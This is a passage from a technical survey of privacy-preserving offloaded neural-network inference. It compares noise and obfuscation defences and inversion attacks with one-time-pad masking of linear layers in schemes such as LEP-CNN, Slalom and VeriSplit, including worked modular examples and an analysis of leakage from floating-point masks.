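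He and colleagues preferred dropout, which sets a random share of the numbers to zero. On CIFAR-10, it brought the attacker's SSIM below 0.25 and reduced accuracy by less than 0.8%. In *Roulette*, Li, Liao and colleagues (2023) found that dropout reduced accuracy on the same dataset much more, from 80.40% to 37.25%. But they lowered the SSIM to about 0.11, so much of the disagreement may be about how blurred an image must be to count as protected.

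Generative attacks have weakened several of these defences. Ren and colleagues tested two on the first stage of ResNet-50: noise combined with NoPeek, a training method that limits what feature maps reveal, and DISCO, which suppresses some of the channels. The defences reduced the share of reconstructions that the classifier labelled correctly from 71.3% to 62.2% and 59.0% respectively.

Perera and colleagues also attacked DISCO, at a setting that lowered the network's accuracy by 2.0%. They ran a segmentation model on the original and reconstructed images and scored how well the objects it outlined matched. DISCO lowered this score only from 65.9% to 60.2%. Heavy JPEG compression of the feature maps, which isn't meant as a defence, lowered it to 37.7% and reduced accuracy by only 0.8%. In these tests they trained the attack on the altered feature maps, which an attacker can do without knowing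 how the defence works if they can collect examples with it switched on.

### Learned obfuscation

The device can scramble the data with a small network instead of adding noise, in a way that still lets the server's model classify it. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2019) describe one such network, ObfNet, in *Lightweight and Unobtrusive Data Obfuscation at IoT Edge for Remote Inference*. The server puts an untrained ObfNet in front of its existing model, freezes the model's weights and trains the ObfNet until the pair classifies correctly. It makes many ObfNets and sends each device its own set, from which the device picks one at random. Accuracy generally fell by no more than 1%, from about 99%, and obfuscating each input took a few milliseconds and at most 10 millijoules on a small board with an AI accelerator.

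The evidence that ObfNets protect privacy is weak. Ten volunteers listened to scrambled recordings of spoken digits and identified 4% to 7% of them, no better than guessing, and Xu and colleagues judged the scrambled images by eye. These tests don't rule out an attack by a decoder, because decoders can reconstruct inputs from feature maps that people can't read. Xu and colleagues argue that nobody can recover the exact original because an ObfNet maps many inputs to the same output, but attackers can approximately invert CNN layers that have the same property. The server also trained every ObfNet, so it could train a decoder for each one. Some versions pass each digit through a bottleneck of only 8 numbers, which must destroy a lot of detail, but the output still has to reveal which digit it is so that the server can recognise it.

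Roulette scrambles feature maps with layers that it keeps secret. The device's owner retrains the model's first layers on private data with shuffled labels, so that the server classifies the feature map of a cat as a dog, for example. The device then looks up the real answer in a table. Li and colleagues also add noise and dropout. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 80.40% to 71.46%, and the SSIM of the attacker's reconstructions fell from 0.43 to 0.10. Noise alone, without retraining, reduced accuracy to 11.32%.

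However, the attack in that test inverts the original first layers, not the retrained ones that produced the feature map, so the test covers only a receiver with the wrong weights. A receiver that obtained the retrained layers, or some pairs of images and feature maps made with them, would have a much better chance of recovering the images. The retrained layers in effect serve as a secret key, and the device uses the same key for every image. Li and colleagues also tested whether a server could work out the shuffled labels, and found a high risk when the device's data resembled the server's own. The newer attacks by Ren and colleagues and by Perera and colleagues were not tried on ObfNet or Roulette, so how well either would resist them is unknown.

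### Splitting deeper

Running more layers on the device makes the feature map harder to invert. He et al. saw the sharpest drop in the quality of recovered images at the first fully connected layer, which mixes information from the whole image and usually has fewer outputs than inputs. They recommend keeping at least one such layer on the device.

For AlexNet, this advice defeats the purpose of offloading. If the device runs every layer through the first fully-connected one, the two layers left to offload account for only 41.7 million of the 2.27 billion operations, or 1.8%. Noise also reduces accuracy more when the device runs more layers. In Ryu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with ε = 200, the relative accuracy loss was 8.5% with one convolution on the device and 17.5% with three. The protection is also only partial, since Ren and colleagues still recovered recognisable images from the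 last stage of ResNet-50.

Masked offloading therefore has to hide feature maps as well as the image. Of AlexNet's eight offloaded layers, the first takes the image as input and the other seven take feature maps. Masking only the image would give the edge device the same kind of feature maps that split inference exposes, along with the weights needed to invert them. The offloading device has to mask the input of every linear layer, and the outputs must also stay hidden, including the final scores. He and colleagues cite earlier work that reconstructed inputs from a network's output probabilities alone.

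## Masking a linear layer, step by step

The IoT device in LEP-CNN can undo its masks because every output of a linear layer is a weighted sum of its inputs. If the edge device gets xⱼ + rⱼ instead of xⱼ, the sum becomes

Σ wⱼ(xⱼ + rⱼ) = Σ wⱼxⱼ + Σ wⱼrⱼ.

The first sum on the right is the output the IoT device needs. The second is the unmasking term, which depends only on the weights and the mask, so the device's owner can compute it before the camera takes a picture.

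### The two routines

Tian and colleagues use one routine for convolutional layers and another for fully-connected layers. Each has an offline phase, which the owner runs on a laptop, and an online phase, which starts when the IoT device has an image to classify.

For a convolutional layer whose input has D channels of n by n numbers, the owner draws D random grids of the same size, R₁ to R_D. The owner then runs these grids through the layer as if they were an image. For each kernel i, this means convolving every grid with the matching slice of the kernel and adding up the D results:

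αᵢ = Σ Conv(R_d, i), summed over d from 1 to D.

The owner loads the grids and the αᵢ onto the device. Tian and colleagues call them encryption keys and decryption keys. Once the device has an image, the online phase goes as follows:

1. The IoT device adds the masks to the layer's input, channel by channel, and sends the masked grids I_d + R_d.
2. The edge device runs its ordinary convolution on them and returns Σ Conv(I_d + R_d, i) for each kernel.
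3. The IoT device subtracts αᵢ, which leaves Σ Conv(I_d, i), the layer's real output.
4. The IoT device applies the activation function and, if there is one, the pooling layer.
5. It adds the next linear layer's masks to the result and sends that off in turn.

Some convolutional layers add a border of zeros to their input. The edge device can add this border after masking, as long as the owner put the same border around the random grids when computing the αᵢ. The border then adds nothing to either sum.

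The fully connected routine works the same way, but its input is a list V of m numbers instead of grids. The owner draws a list R of m random numbers and computes an unmasking term for each neuron j, βⱼ = Σ Rᵢwᵢⱼ. The device sends V + R, receives each neuron's output plus βⱼ, and subtracts βⱼ. After the last layer, the device has the score for each class.

Tramèr and Boneh describe a convolution as copying out the patch of input under each kernel position, then multiplying the patches by a matrix of weights. Copying only moves numbers around, so a convolution is also a matrix product, and the same identity covers both routines.

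For one AlexNet image, the owner must prepare 415,035 random numbers and 659,272 unmasking terms. The IoT device does one addition or subtraction for each, 1,074,307 in all, compared with 2.27 billion operations for the layers it offloads. The edge device does no extra arithmetic, because a masked array has the same dimensions as an unmasked one. Masking and unmasking don't use the weights, so the IoT device needs to store them only if it also checks the edge device's results.

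### An example modulo 97

This example uses a layer with one 3 by 3 input channel and one 2 by 2 kernel, whose rows are (1 2) and (0 1). The kernel moves one place at a time, and all arithmetic is modulo 97.

| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input x | 3 1 2 | 0 4 1 | 5 2 3 |
| Mask r | 50 81 7 | 33 12 90 | 64 5 71 |
| Masked input x + r | 53 82 9 | 33 16 91 | 69 7 74 |

The kernel fits in four positions, so there are four outputs. For the top-left position, the edge device computes 1 × 53 + 2 × 82 + 0 × 33 + 1 × 16 = 233, which is 39 modulo 97. The owner computed the same sum for the mask beforehand and got 50 + 162 + 0 + 12 = 224, which is 30 modulo 97. The IoT device subtracts 30 from 39 and gets 9. Applying the kernel to the real input also gives 3 + 2 + 0 + 4 = 9.

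| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edge device returns f(x + r) | 39 | 94 | 72 | 78 |
| Unmasking terms f(r) | 30 | 88 | 62 | 69 |
| Result f(x) | 9 | 6 | 10 | 9 |

### The bias

Many layers add a constant b, called the bias, to each output, so they compute Wx + b, where W stands for the weights. The equations in LEP-CNN leave out the bias, but VeriSplit (Zhang and colleagues) includes it. The edge device adds b as usual and returns W(x + r) + b. The IoT device then subtracts only Wr, which leaves Wx + b. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) handles the bias the same way for large language models, with a TEE in place of the IoT device and a graphics processor in place of the edge device.

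If the layer in the example has a bias of −7, the edge device returns 32, 87, 65 and 71. Subtracting the same unmasking terms as before gives 2, 96, 3 and 2. The 96 represents −1, because 96 + 1 is 97, which is 0 modulo 97. In general, the upper half of the range represents negative numbers. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, leaving the device with 2, 0, 3 and 2.

If the owner runs the mask through the whole layer, including the bias, the output is Wr + b, and subtracting that would remove the bias from the result. Tian and colleagues tell the owner to feed the random numbers through the layer, and AlexNet's layers have biases, so someone who followed the instructions literally could make this mistake. Their own program presumably avoided it, since they report the same 80.1% accuracy with and without masking. The owner can either switch the bias off while preparing the unmasking terms or have the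 device add it back.

The four numbers now go into a fully-connected layer. Suppose a neuron has weights 1, 2, 1 and 1, and the fresh masks are 20, 95, 41 and 60. The device sends 22, 95, 44 and 62. The edge device returns 22 + 190 + 44 + 62 = 318, which is 27 modulo 97. The unmasking term is 20 + 190 + 41 + 60 = 311, which is 20 modulo 97. Subtracting it gives 27 − 20 = 7, the correct output (2 + 0 + 3 + 2).

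### Why the masked input reveals nothing

Suppose a layer has m inputs, each a whole number from 0 to p − 1, and the owner draws every mask value uniformly and independently from the same range. Fix any input x, and any array c that the edge device might receive. The IoT device sends c exactly when r = c − x modulo p. Only one of the pᵐ possible masks satisfies this, and all of them are equally likely, so

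Pr[x + r = c] = Pr[r = c − x] = 1/pᵐ.

The probability doesn't depend on x. Every picture produces every possible message equally often.

This means that receiving the message can't change what the operator believes about the picture. By Bayes' rule,

Pr[x | c] = Pr[c | x] × Pr[x] / Pr[c].

Both Pr[c | x] and Pr[c] equal 1/pᵐ, so they cancel and leave Pr[x]. An operator who thought the picture had a 90% chance of showing a car before seeing c still thinks so after seeing it.

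In the example, any of the 97⁹ possible images (about 7.6 × 10¹⁷), combined with its own mask, could have produced the nine numbers that the edge device receives.

This is the standard argument for the one-time pad. The chapter *One-Time Pad and the Provable Security Mindset* in the textbook *Joy of Cryptography* goes through it for both bit strings and modular addition. The proof assumes nothing about x, so it doesn't matter that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. The proof holds even if the attacker chooses the message, as an operator could by holding a sign up to the camera. It requires only that the owner draw the mask uniformly, keep it secret and use it once.

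The device adds the mask because multiplication would leave zeros unchanged. Multiplying the whole image by one secret number s would be easier to undo, since f(sx) = s × f(x), and the owner wouldn't have to prepare any unmasking terms. But every black pixel would stay black. Feature maps would leak even more, because ReLU fills them with zeros and the edge device would see where they are. The textbook shows the same problem in a faulty version of the one-time pad that combines message and key with a bitwise AND, so an all-zero message always encrypts to all zeros.

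The proof as given applies to masks added modulo p, like Slalom's. LEP-CNN adds 160-bit masks without modular reduction, and VeriSplit uses floating-point masks, so the secrecy of both schemes is only approximate.

### All the layers together

The edge device sees eight masked arrays for each AlexNet image. The layer inputs they mask are closely related because each is computed from the one before, so in principle an operator might learn something by comparing the arrays, even though each input is perfectly hidden on its own.

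Drawing each layer's mask independently prevents this. The picture and the weights determine all eight layer inputs, x₁ to x₈. For any eight arrays c₁ to c₈, exactly one set of masks produces them, namely rᵢ = cᵢ − xᵢ for each layer i. The calculation is therefore the same as for a single layer, except that m is now 415,035, the total number of inputs to the eight layers.

Slalom's masks come from a pseudorandom generator, so Tramèr and Boneh prove privacy by comparing the protocol with a version that uses truly random masks. In that version, the server's views for any two inputs have exactly the same distribution. If an efficient test could tell the server's real views for two inputs apart, it could also tell the generator's output from true randomness, which a secure generator doesn't allow. The real views are therefore computationally indistinguishable.

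### Why the outputs are hidden too

The edge device also sees each layer's output, f(x) + f(r). The one-time pad argument doesn't apply directly here, because f(r) may not be uniformly random. AlexNet's first convolution has almost twice as many outputs as inputs, so there are far fewer possible masks than possible output arrays. The unmasking terms therefore can't all be independent, which would normally be a warning sign in a pad.

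Seeing f(x + r) tells the operator nothing about the picture, because the edge device calculated it from the weights and the masked input, which it already had. Anything the operator could work out from f(x + r) they could also work out from x + r, which has the same distribution for every picture. The same is true of anything else they compute from the masked input, such as the output of a different layer or of a face recognition network.

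This is also why the inversion attacks on split inference fail against LEP-CNN. They start from the real feature map f(x), but the edge device has only f(x + r). Inverting 39, 94, 72 and 78 can at best recover 53, 82, 9 and the rest of the masked input, which the edge device already received from the IoT device. Training a decoder doesn't help either. An operator who knows the scheme can make training examples by masking any number of their own photographs, but the masked values have no statistical connection to the photographs. A decoder trained to minimise squared error would therefore learn to output the same average picture every time.

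Tian and colleagues deal with inversion attacks in two sentences, arguing that the edge device only has encrypted outputs, and the proof supports them. Batan Arachchige and colleagues tested the effect of masking on language models. An attacker with the unmasked intermediate values reconstructed users' prompts with almost 80% accuracy. When the values were masked, the same attack did not do significantly better than guessing words that unrelated prompts have in common, even after training on masked examples. Their masks are Gaussian noise, which the proof for uniform masks doesn't cover, so the experiment is more important evidence for their scheme than it would be for Slalom.

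Masking protects only the data that the camera and the edge devices exchange. If the camera publishes its final scores, or visibly acts on them, an edge device's operator can use that information like anyone else.

### Why every linear layer needs its own round trip

The activation and pooling layers make it impossible to send one masked image and have the edge device run the whole network, although that would be much more convenient.

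Suppose the edge device in the example applied ReLU to its masked outputs (without the bias). It would treat 39 as positive and 94, 72 and 78 as −3, −25 and −19, so it would return 39, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the unmasking terms then gives 9, 9, 35 and 28. The real outputs are 9, 6, 10 and 9, which ReLU should have left unchanged because they are all positive. Only the first result is correct, because its masked value also happened to be positive.

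The owner can't precompute an unmasking term for a nonlinear function g. The difference between g(y + s) and g(y) depends on y as well as on the mask s, and y doesn't exist yet when the owner prepares the masks.

Max-pooling fails in a similar way. The largest masked output is 94, in the top-right position, and unmasking it gives 6, but the real maximum is 10, at the bottom left. A uniform mask must destroy the order of the numbers, because an edge device that could pick out the largest value would know where in the image the strongest response was.

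Multiplying two masked values also causes a problem. The product (x + r)(y + s) equals xy + xs + ry + rs, and the owner can't compute the two middle terms in advance because they mix masks with private values. CNN layers avoid this because one factor is always a fixed weight. Language models do multiply private values by each other, and Batan Arachchige and colleagues keep the element-wise products inside the TEE, along with the activation functions.

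Each of AlexNet's eight linear layers therefore needs its own exchange. The IoT device can't start a layer until the previous one has finished, so the exchanges for one image happen one after another.

The number of round trips depends on the network's depth, so a network with fewer weights can need more of them. In Tramèr and Boneh's tests, VGG16 has 138.4 million weights and 16 linear layers, while ResNet-50 has 25.5 million weights and 50 layers. MobileNet, a CNN designed for weak devices, has 4.2 million weights and 28 layers, so it would need more than three times as many exchanges as AlexNet. *ShadowNet* (2020) uses the same masks between a phone's TEE and its ordinary processor to hide an app's model from the phone's user. Its version of ResNet-44 has to switch between them 44 times for each image.

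A designer can reduce the number of linear layers by removing the activations between them, because two linear layers in a row amount to one. MobileNet splits most of its convolutions into two steps with an activation in between. Tramèr and Boneh also tested a version without these activations, which has 15 linear layers instead of 28 and about 6.7 million layer inputs and outputs per image instead of 10.5 million. They cite earlier work in which removing these activations made the network more accurate, so the change may not reduce accuracy, but the network must be trained without them.

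Networks with branches need only a small change. A ResNet adds the outputs of two paths before applying an activation function. Tramèr and Boneh run the masked exchange on each path in turn, and the trusted side then adds the unmasked results and applies the activation.

### Why a mask works only once

If the IoT device masks two inputs, x and x′, with the same r, subtracting one message from the other removes the mask, as with any one-time pad:

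(x + r) − (x′ + r) = x − x′.

If the second input differs from the first only in its middle number, which is 9 instead of 4, the device sends 21 in the middle instead of 16. Subtracting gives 5 in the middle and 0 everywhere else. With a fixed camera, the unchanged background subtracts to zero, so the operator would see the outline of a person walking through an otherwise blank scene.

Reusing a key can also expose images that are unrelated to each other. Brown University's *One Time Pad*, a classroom demonstration, encrypts two images with the same key and combines the results, which leaks information about both. In Cryptosmith's example, *Stream Cipher Reuse*, a smiley face and the message "Send Cash" are both clearly legible in the combined image. The same article describes the best-known case of key reuse, in which Soviet agencies reused their one-time pads, allowing American codebreakers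 to read thousands of spy messages in the 1940s and 1950s.

The damage is greater if the operator knows one of the pictures, because they can subtract it from its masked version to get the mask, then recover every other picture that used the same mask. This could easily happen with a security camera, whose image may be almost entirely black on a dark night. Then x is close to zero everywhere, and the camera sends little more than the mask.

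The layers within one image also need separate masks. AlexNet's fourth and fifth convolutions both take 13 × 13 × 384 = 64,896 inputs, so the same mask would fit both. Reusing it would save some storage but would reveal the difference between the two inputs, x₅ − x₄, to the edge device. The device has the weights, so it also knows how the network computes x₅ from x₄. That gives it 64,896 equations in 64,896 unknowns, which may well be enough to recover both feature maps.

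ShadowNet, like LEP-CNN, uses a fresh mask for every convolutional layer and every image. A device can safely resend a lost message, because an identical copy gives the edge device no new information. If the device sends a new photograph instead, it must use a new mask.

Using each mask only once requires storing more than a million numbers per image. Some schemes therefore make new masks by combining random values from a fixed pool, which *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) identifies as a fundamental security flaw.

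## How the numbers are represented, and what that leaks

The one-time-pad proof applies to Slalom, which uses modular arithmetic, but not to LEP-CNN, which uses very large whole numbers, or VeriSplit, which uses floating-point numbers, the format developers normally use to train CNNs. LEP-CNN and VeriSplit leak very different amounts of information.

Cryptographers distinguish three strengths of hiding. With perfect hiding, the masked number has exactly the same distribution whatever the secret is. With statistical hiding, the distributions for different secrets differ so little that even unlimited computing power almost never helps an observer. Computational hiding protects only against observers with limited computing power.

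### Very large integers without a modulus

Suppose the secret is a digit from 0 to 9 and the mask is a random whole number from 0 to 999. Any sum from 9 to 999 fits all ten digits equally well, so it reveals nothing. But a sum of 4 rules out every digit above 4, and a sum of 1,008 can only be 9 + 999. If the digit is 3, six masks (0 to 5) give a sum below 9 and three masks (997 to 999) give a sum above 999. So nine of the thousand masks reveal something, and the total is the same for every other digit.

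LEP-CNN works the same way in binary. The secret M has γ bits, so it lies between 0 and 2^γ − 1, and the mask has λ bits. For a given M, 2^γ − 1 − M masks give a sum that is too low to fit every possible secret, and M masks give one that is too high. Adding these cancels M:

Pr[exposed] = (2^γ − 1)/2^λ < 2^−(λ−γ).

Tian and colleagues count every mask within 2^γ of either end of the range as unsafe. The unsafe fraction is then 2 × 2^γ/2^λ = 2^−(λ−γ−1), about twice the exact figure.

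The scheme uses 160-bit masks, and its target is a chance of exposing a secret below 2⁻¹²⁸. A secret can therefore have at most 30 bits, for which the bound is 2⁻¹²⁹. The bound for an 8-bit pixel is 2⁻¹⁵¹, while a 32-bit number would just miss the target. A camera that sends 720 AlexNet images a day for ten years masks about 2⁴⁰ numbers, and the chance that any 30-bit secret among them is exposed is below 2⁻⁸⁹.

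Tian and colleagues state their theorem for attackers with limited computing power, but the counting argument doesn't use that limit. If the masks are truly random, LEP-CNN's hiding is statistical, a stronger guarantee than they claim.

Tian and colleagues don't explain how their prototype stores such large masks. It uses TensorFlow and Keras, whose standard numeric types stop at 64 bits. A single-precision floating-point number overflows at about 2¹²⁸. A double-precision one can hold a number near 2¹⁶⁰, but only to 53 significant bits, so adding a 30-bit secret to a typical mask would round the secret away. A program could split each number into shorter pieces and run the layer on each piece, but that would take several times as long. In their tests, the edge device took 0.123 seconds per image on masked data and 0.106 seconds on unmasked data, so it probably wasn't computing with 160-bit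 numbers.

LEP-CNN counts 160 bits for every number the edge device returns. In AlexNet's fourth convolution, each output is a sum of 3,456 products, so with 8-bit weights it would need about 180 bits. The edge device could keep only the lowest 160 bits, which amounts to working modulo 2¹⁶⁰. If the camera did the same when adding the masks, the results would still be correct and the masks would hide the inputs perfectly. But LEP-CNN needs such long masks only because it has no modulus. With one, 160 bits would be unnecessary, because the modulus only has to be large enough for the real outputs.

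### Slalom: whole numbers modulo a prime

Tramèr and Boneh designed Slalom for cloud services whose users don't trust the provider. The user sends an image over an encrypted channel to a TEE inside the provider's machine. The TEE could run the whole network itself, but slowly. With MobileNet, an Intel SGX TEE processed 16 images a second, while an unprotected graphics processor processed 900. So the TEE takes the IoT device's role and offloads the linear layers to the untrusted graphics processor.

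Modular arithmetic needs whole numbers, so Slalom multiplies every weight and input by 2⁸ = 256 and rounds the result. A weight of 0.3 becomes 77 and an input of 1.7 becomes 435. Their product, 33,495, is scaled by 256² = 2¹⁶. After unmasking, the TEE divides by 256 and rounds again to get 131, which represents 131/256, or about 0.512. The exact product is 0.51. Slalom multiplies the bias by 2¹⁶ at the start to match the scale of the products.

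Slalom's modulus is the prime 2²⁴ − 3, which suits floating-point hardware because single precision can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ exactly. Tramèr and Boneh found floating-point instructions more efficient than integer ones on Intel processors. Products of masked inputs and weights are larger, so Slalom computes them in double precision, which is exact for whole numbers up to 2⁵³. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, each product is at most 2²⁴ × 2⁸ = 2³², and the processor can add about two million of them before it has to reduce the sum modulo p.

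A modulus of this size limits how finely Slalom can round. Outputs are scaled by 2¹⁶ and half the range represents negative numbers, so real outputs must lie between about −128 and 128. An output outside this range would wrap around and be completely wrong. Multiplying by 512 instead of 256 would halve the rounding error but narrow the range to about ±32.

In Tramèr and Boneh's tests, rounding lowered ImageNet accuracy only slightly, from 71.0% to 70.6% for VGG16, from 70.7% to 70.5% for MobileNet and from 76.9% to 76.4% for ResNet-50.

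Slalom processed 10.7 times as many images per second as the TEE alone for VGG16, and 4.1 times as many for the MobileNet version with fewer activations, while keeping the inputs private and checking the results with a random test called Freivalds' algorithm. Without the check, the gains rose to 13.0 and 5.0 times. All these figures cover only the online phase, with the unmasking terms already in memory. Part of the gain for VGG16 comes from SGX having only 128 MB of protected memory for a network of about 500 MB. On the same processor without SGX, the gain with privacy was 8.1 times. The gains of 4.4 to 9.0 times for ResNets come from a preliminary program that performed all the necessary operations but lacked proper unmasking terms.

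Rounding did more damage to a language model, Llama-3.2-3B, when Batan Arachchige and colleagues applied Slalom's masking to it with 8-bit rounding and a prime of about 10.5 million. None of 100 answers matched the original model's answer exactly, and only 20% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) matched. Matching tokens is a harsh test because one changed token can alter everything after it. The answers still scored 93% on a measure of similarity in meaning.

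This loss comes from the coarse rounding and the small modulus, and a designer can change both. Batan Arachchige and colleagues nevertheless describe it as impossible to tune, unlike the error in their own floating-point scheme. A larger modulus would allow finer rounding and still hide the inputs perfectly, but it would slow the arithmetic and possibly increase traffic.

Masking doesn't need a prime modulus, although Freivalds' algorithm as Slalom uses it does. Whole numbers modulo a prime form a finite field, in which division by anything except zero also works. *CryptGPU* (2021), a system that runs cryptographic protocols on graphics processors, also rounds to whole numbers and uses a modulus large enough to prevent overflow. It avoids protocols with a lot of finite-field arithmetic because they are harder to run efficiently on graphics processors. With a modulus of 2³² and Slalom's rounding,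 a camera would send four bytes per number and could represent real outputs up to about ±32,768.

### VeriSplit: floating-point masks

Zhang and colleagues chose floating-point masks so that camera vendors would not have to convert their models and risk losing accuracy. They used a Raspberry Pi 4 as the camera and a gaming PC with a powerful graphics card as the worker, and connected the two by WiFi or Ethernet.

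VeriSplit tested its masks only on vision transformers, a newer type of image model, and offloaded only some of their fully-connected layers. For VGG16, the CNN in its tests, it sent the worker the unmasked picture and protected only the correctness of the result. VeriSplit considered masking impractical for VGG16 because convolutional layers produce so much intermediate data that transferring it back and forth would take too long. The analysis of what the masks leak applies to any linear layer, but VeriSplit's speed with masks on a CNN is unknown.

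VeriSplit draws each mask uniformly between −kd and kd, where d is the difference between the largest and smallest possible inputs and k sets how large the masks can be relative to that range. Real numbers have no natural point at which to wrap around, so masked values near the ends of their range can leak information about the inputs, as in LEP-CNN.

Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who knows that the input is either x₁ or x₂, which are d apart. The two ranges of possible masked values overlap, except for a stretch of length d at each end. A masked value in one of these stretches reveals which input it was. Together the ranges cover a length of (2k + 1)d, so they estimate the chance of exposure as

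2d/((2k + 1)d) = 2/(2k + 1).

This calculation treats every point in the combined range as equally likely, which isn't quite right. If the input is x₁, the masked value is uniform over a range of length 2kd, and only one of the two revealing stretches lies in that range. The actual chance is therefore d/(2kd) = 1/(2k), and it is the same for x₂. At k = 10, the estimate is 9.5% and the correct figure is 5%. The estimate overstates the chance of a leak for every k that VeriSplit allows.

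Guo, Hannun and colleagues (2020), in *Secure multiparty computations in floating-point arithmetic*, reach the same figure using information theory. They prove that if a secret lies between −a and a, and the mask is uniform between −b and b with b larger than a, the masked value reveals at most a/b bits about the secret. In VeriSplit's terms, a is d/2 and b is kd, which gives 1/(2k) bits. The leak reaches this bound when the secret is equally likely to be either extreme, and each exposure then reveals one full bit.

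An AlexNet input has 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 numbers. At k = 1,000, the formula from Zhang and colleagues predicts 2 × 154,587/2,001 ≈ 155 exposed numbers per image, while the corrected formula predicts 154,587/2,000 ≈ 77. An exposed pixel value may be only partly known. If the pixel could be any shade from black to white, a masked value near the end of the range only rules out some shades. 77 bits is very little compared with the 1.2 million bits in an uncompressed image with 8 bits per number.

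The owner has to choose the size of the masks before the camera takes a picture. This makes inputs to later layers harder to protect than pixels, which have a fixed range, because ReLU outputs have no upper limit. If a layer input were ten times as large as the owner had allowed for, the chance of exposure would be about ten times as high.

### Many pixels and many pictures

To find out what k means in practice, Zhang and colleagues simulated an attacker who sees one masked number and guesses at random from the values that could have produced it. For k above 1, the attacker's average error was no lower than that of guesses made without seeing the masked number. They conclude that k doesn't have to be very large.

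The simulation considers each number separately, but an operator can average many numbers from the same picture. At k = 10, the masks have a standard deviation of about 5.8 times the data range, which hides any single pixel well. But a patch of 50 by 50 pixels in three colours has 7,500 numbers, and averaging them shrinks the noise by a factor of about 87, so the operator would learn the patch's average brightness to within about 7% of the full range. Doing this for every patch in a single masked picture would give a crude thumbnail, a little over four patches wide and high. At k = 1,000, the noise left after averaging would be almost seven times the data range, so the thumbnail would show nothing.

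Repeated pictures of a still scene are a risk even at k = 1,000. Each masked value of an unchanging pixel must lie within kd of the true value, so the operator can use the highest and lowest masked values it has seen to narrow down the true one. After 20,000 pictures, the remaining interval would on average be a fifth of the data range. A camera that sends 720 pictures a day would send that many in four weeks. At k = 10, the same narrowing would take only 200 pictures, or less than seven hours. Changing light and sensor noise would make this harder in practice. Guo and colleagues prove that the leak from masking the same secret several times is at most the sum of the individual leaks, so the total can grow with each new picture. If Slalom's masks were truly random, each of these leaks would be zero.

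### Why the masks can't simply be larger

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, so a large mask leaves fewer digits for the secret. Suppose a computer keeps seven digits and adds a mask of 9,876.543 to the secret 0.1234567. The exact sum is 9,876.6664567, which the computer stores as 9,876.666. Subtracting the mask gives 0.123, which is missing the last four digits of the secret.

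Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. Rounding can therefore change a masked input by up to about kd/2²⁴, which is 0.006% of the data range at k = 1,000 and 6% at k = 1,000,000. The layer's multiplications and additions introduce further rounding errors.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on a vision transformer classifying ImageNet pictures. Masking the data alone did not noticeably affect accuracy until k reached about 10,000. At that size, about 8 of the 154,587 numbers in an AlexNet input would be exposed. When they also masked the model's weights, accuracy began to fall somewhere between k = 10 and k = 100. The edge device then multiplies masked weights by masked data, which produces terms about k² times as large as the real ones, or about 10,000 times as large at k = 100. A vendor that wants to hide both the model and the picture therefore has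 to use masks small enough that the thumbnail attack is a concern.

Batan Arachchige and colleagues found the same trade-off in language models, where doubling the size of the masks doubled the average numerical error. They also artificially increased the error to see how much the model could tolerate. With an average error of 0.001, the answers were 94% similar in meaning to the originals, but similarity fell to 83% at 0.01 and to 10% at 0.02.

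Batan Arachchige and colleagues calculate that double precision would shrink the bound on the error by a factor of about 2²⁹, or 540 million, so the masks could in principle grow by the same factor. It would also double the storage and traffic. They kept the one type of layer that needed double precision inside the TEE instead.

Lower precision makes the problem worse. *DarKnight* (2020), which also adds noise to floating-point data, justifies using floating point by citing the industry's move towards efficient formats such as BFloat16. But BFloat16 has only 8 significant binary digits, so even at k = 10 rounding could change an input by about 4% of the data range. Zhang and colleagues ruled out a small accelerator made for such devices because it lacked high-precision floating-point arithmetic. Floating-point masks avoid converting the model, but they don't work on all the hardware that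 could run it.

### Which privacy claim each format supports

| Format | Hiding with truly random masks | Chance that one number is exposed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160-bit integers without a modulus (LEP-CNN) | Statistical | Below 2⁻¹²⁹ for 30-bit values | None reported |
| Whole numbers modulo 2²⁴ − 3 (Slalom) | Perfect | 0 | Loss of up to 0.5 percentage points |
| Single-precision floating point (VeriSplit) | Limited leak that adds up | 1/(2k), or 0.05% at k = 1,000 | Noticeable from about k = 10,000 |

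Slalom's pseudorandom masks make its hiding computational instead of perfect, which is usually a minor weakness. The leak from floating-point masks is more serious because an operator can exploit it with simple arithmetic.

Some papers on floating-point masks nevertheless use the word "perfect". Guo and colleagues speak of perfect privacy "at a given precision" when the leak is smaller than the rounding error. *Privacy and Integrity Preserving Training Using Trusted Hardware* (2021), a later paper on DarKnight, calculates a leak of at most 5 × 10⁻⁸, below the rounding error of single precision, and calls this perfect privacy. Cryptographers mean something much stronger by the term. Rounding error measures the accuracy of the result, not how much an observer learns, and a small leak can still add up over many numbers and pictures.

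Batan Arachchige and colleagues instead claim differential privacy for their Gaussian masks. Their headline setting of ε = 1 applies to one token in one offloaded operation, but a prompt has many tokens and passes through many such operations. They acknowledge that covering them all would require an overwhelming amount of noise, and they rely partly on their failed attempts to reconstruct prompts as evidence of privacy. Those attempts also failed at ε = 1,000, where the formal guarantee is practically meaningless, but succeeded at 2,500. The failure at ε = 1 could therefore mean that the masks have a wide safety margin, or that a better attack would succeed with much less information.

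## Where the masks come from, and what happens when they are reused

A device that uses each mask only once needs a new set for every image. Tian and colleagues store 20 bytes for each mask value and each unmasking term, or 20.49 MB for one AlexNet image. A 32 GB memory card therefore lasts for about 1,600 images. According to the 2022 paper on the constant-storage scheme, the same card would last for only an estimated 250 images with ResNet-50.

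How long 1,600 sets of masks last depends on the device. Tian and colleagues consider a drone that analyses one picture every ten seconds, and so uses 360 sets in an hour. Most drones can't fly for that long, but even with hour-long flights the card would last for 4.4 of them, and the owner can refill it on the ground. The security camera that analyses 720 images a day uses up its card in 2.2 days. Because the camera stays in one place and has mains power, they suggest that the owner send it new masks over the network. For devices that run a CNN constantly, they recommend a faster processor instead of offloading.

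### Who computes the unmasking terms

A trusted computer has to compute f(r) in advance. The device itself is too slow, because running a layer on a mask takes as much work as running it on a picture. The edge device is fast enough, but it would need to have r, which would let it remove the mask. In LEP-CNN, the owner's laptop computes f(r) in 114 milliseconds per image, so filling a card takes about three minutes of computing, plus the time to copy 32 GB.

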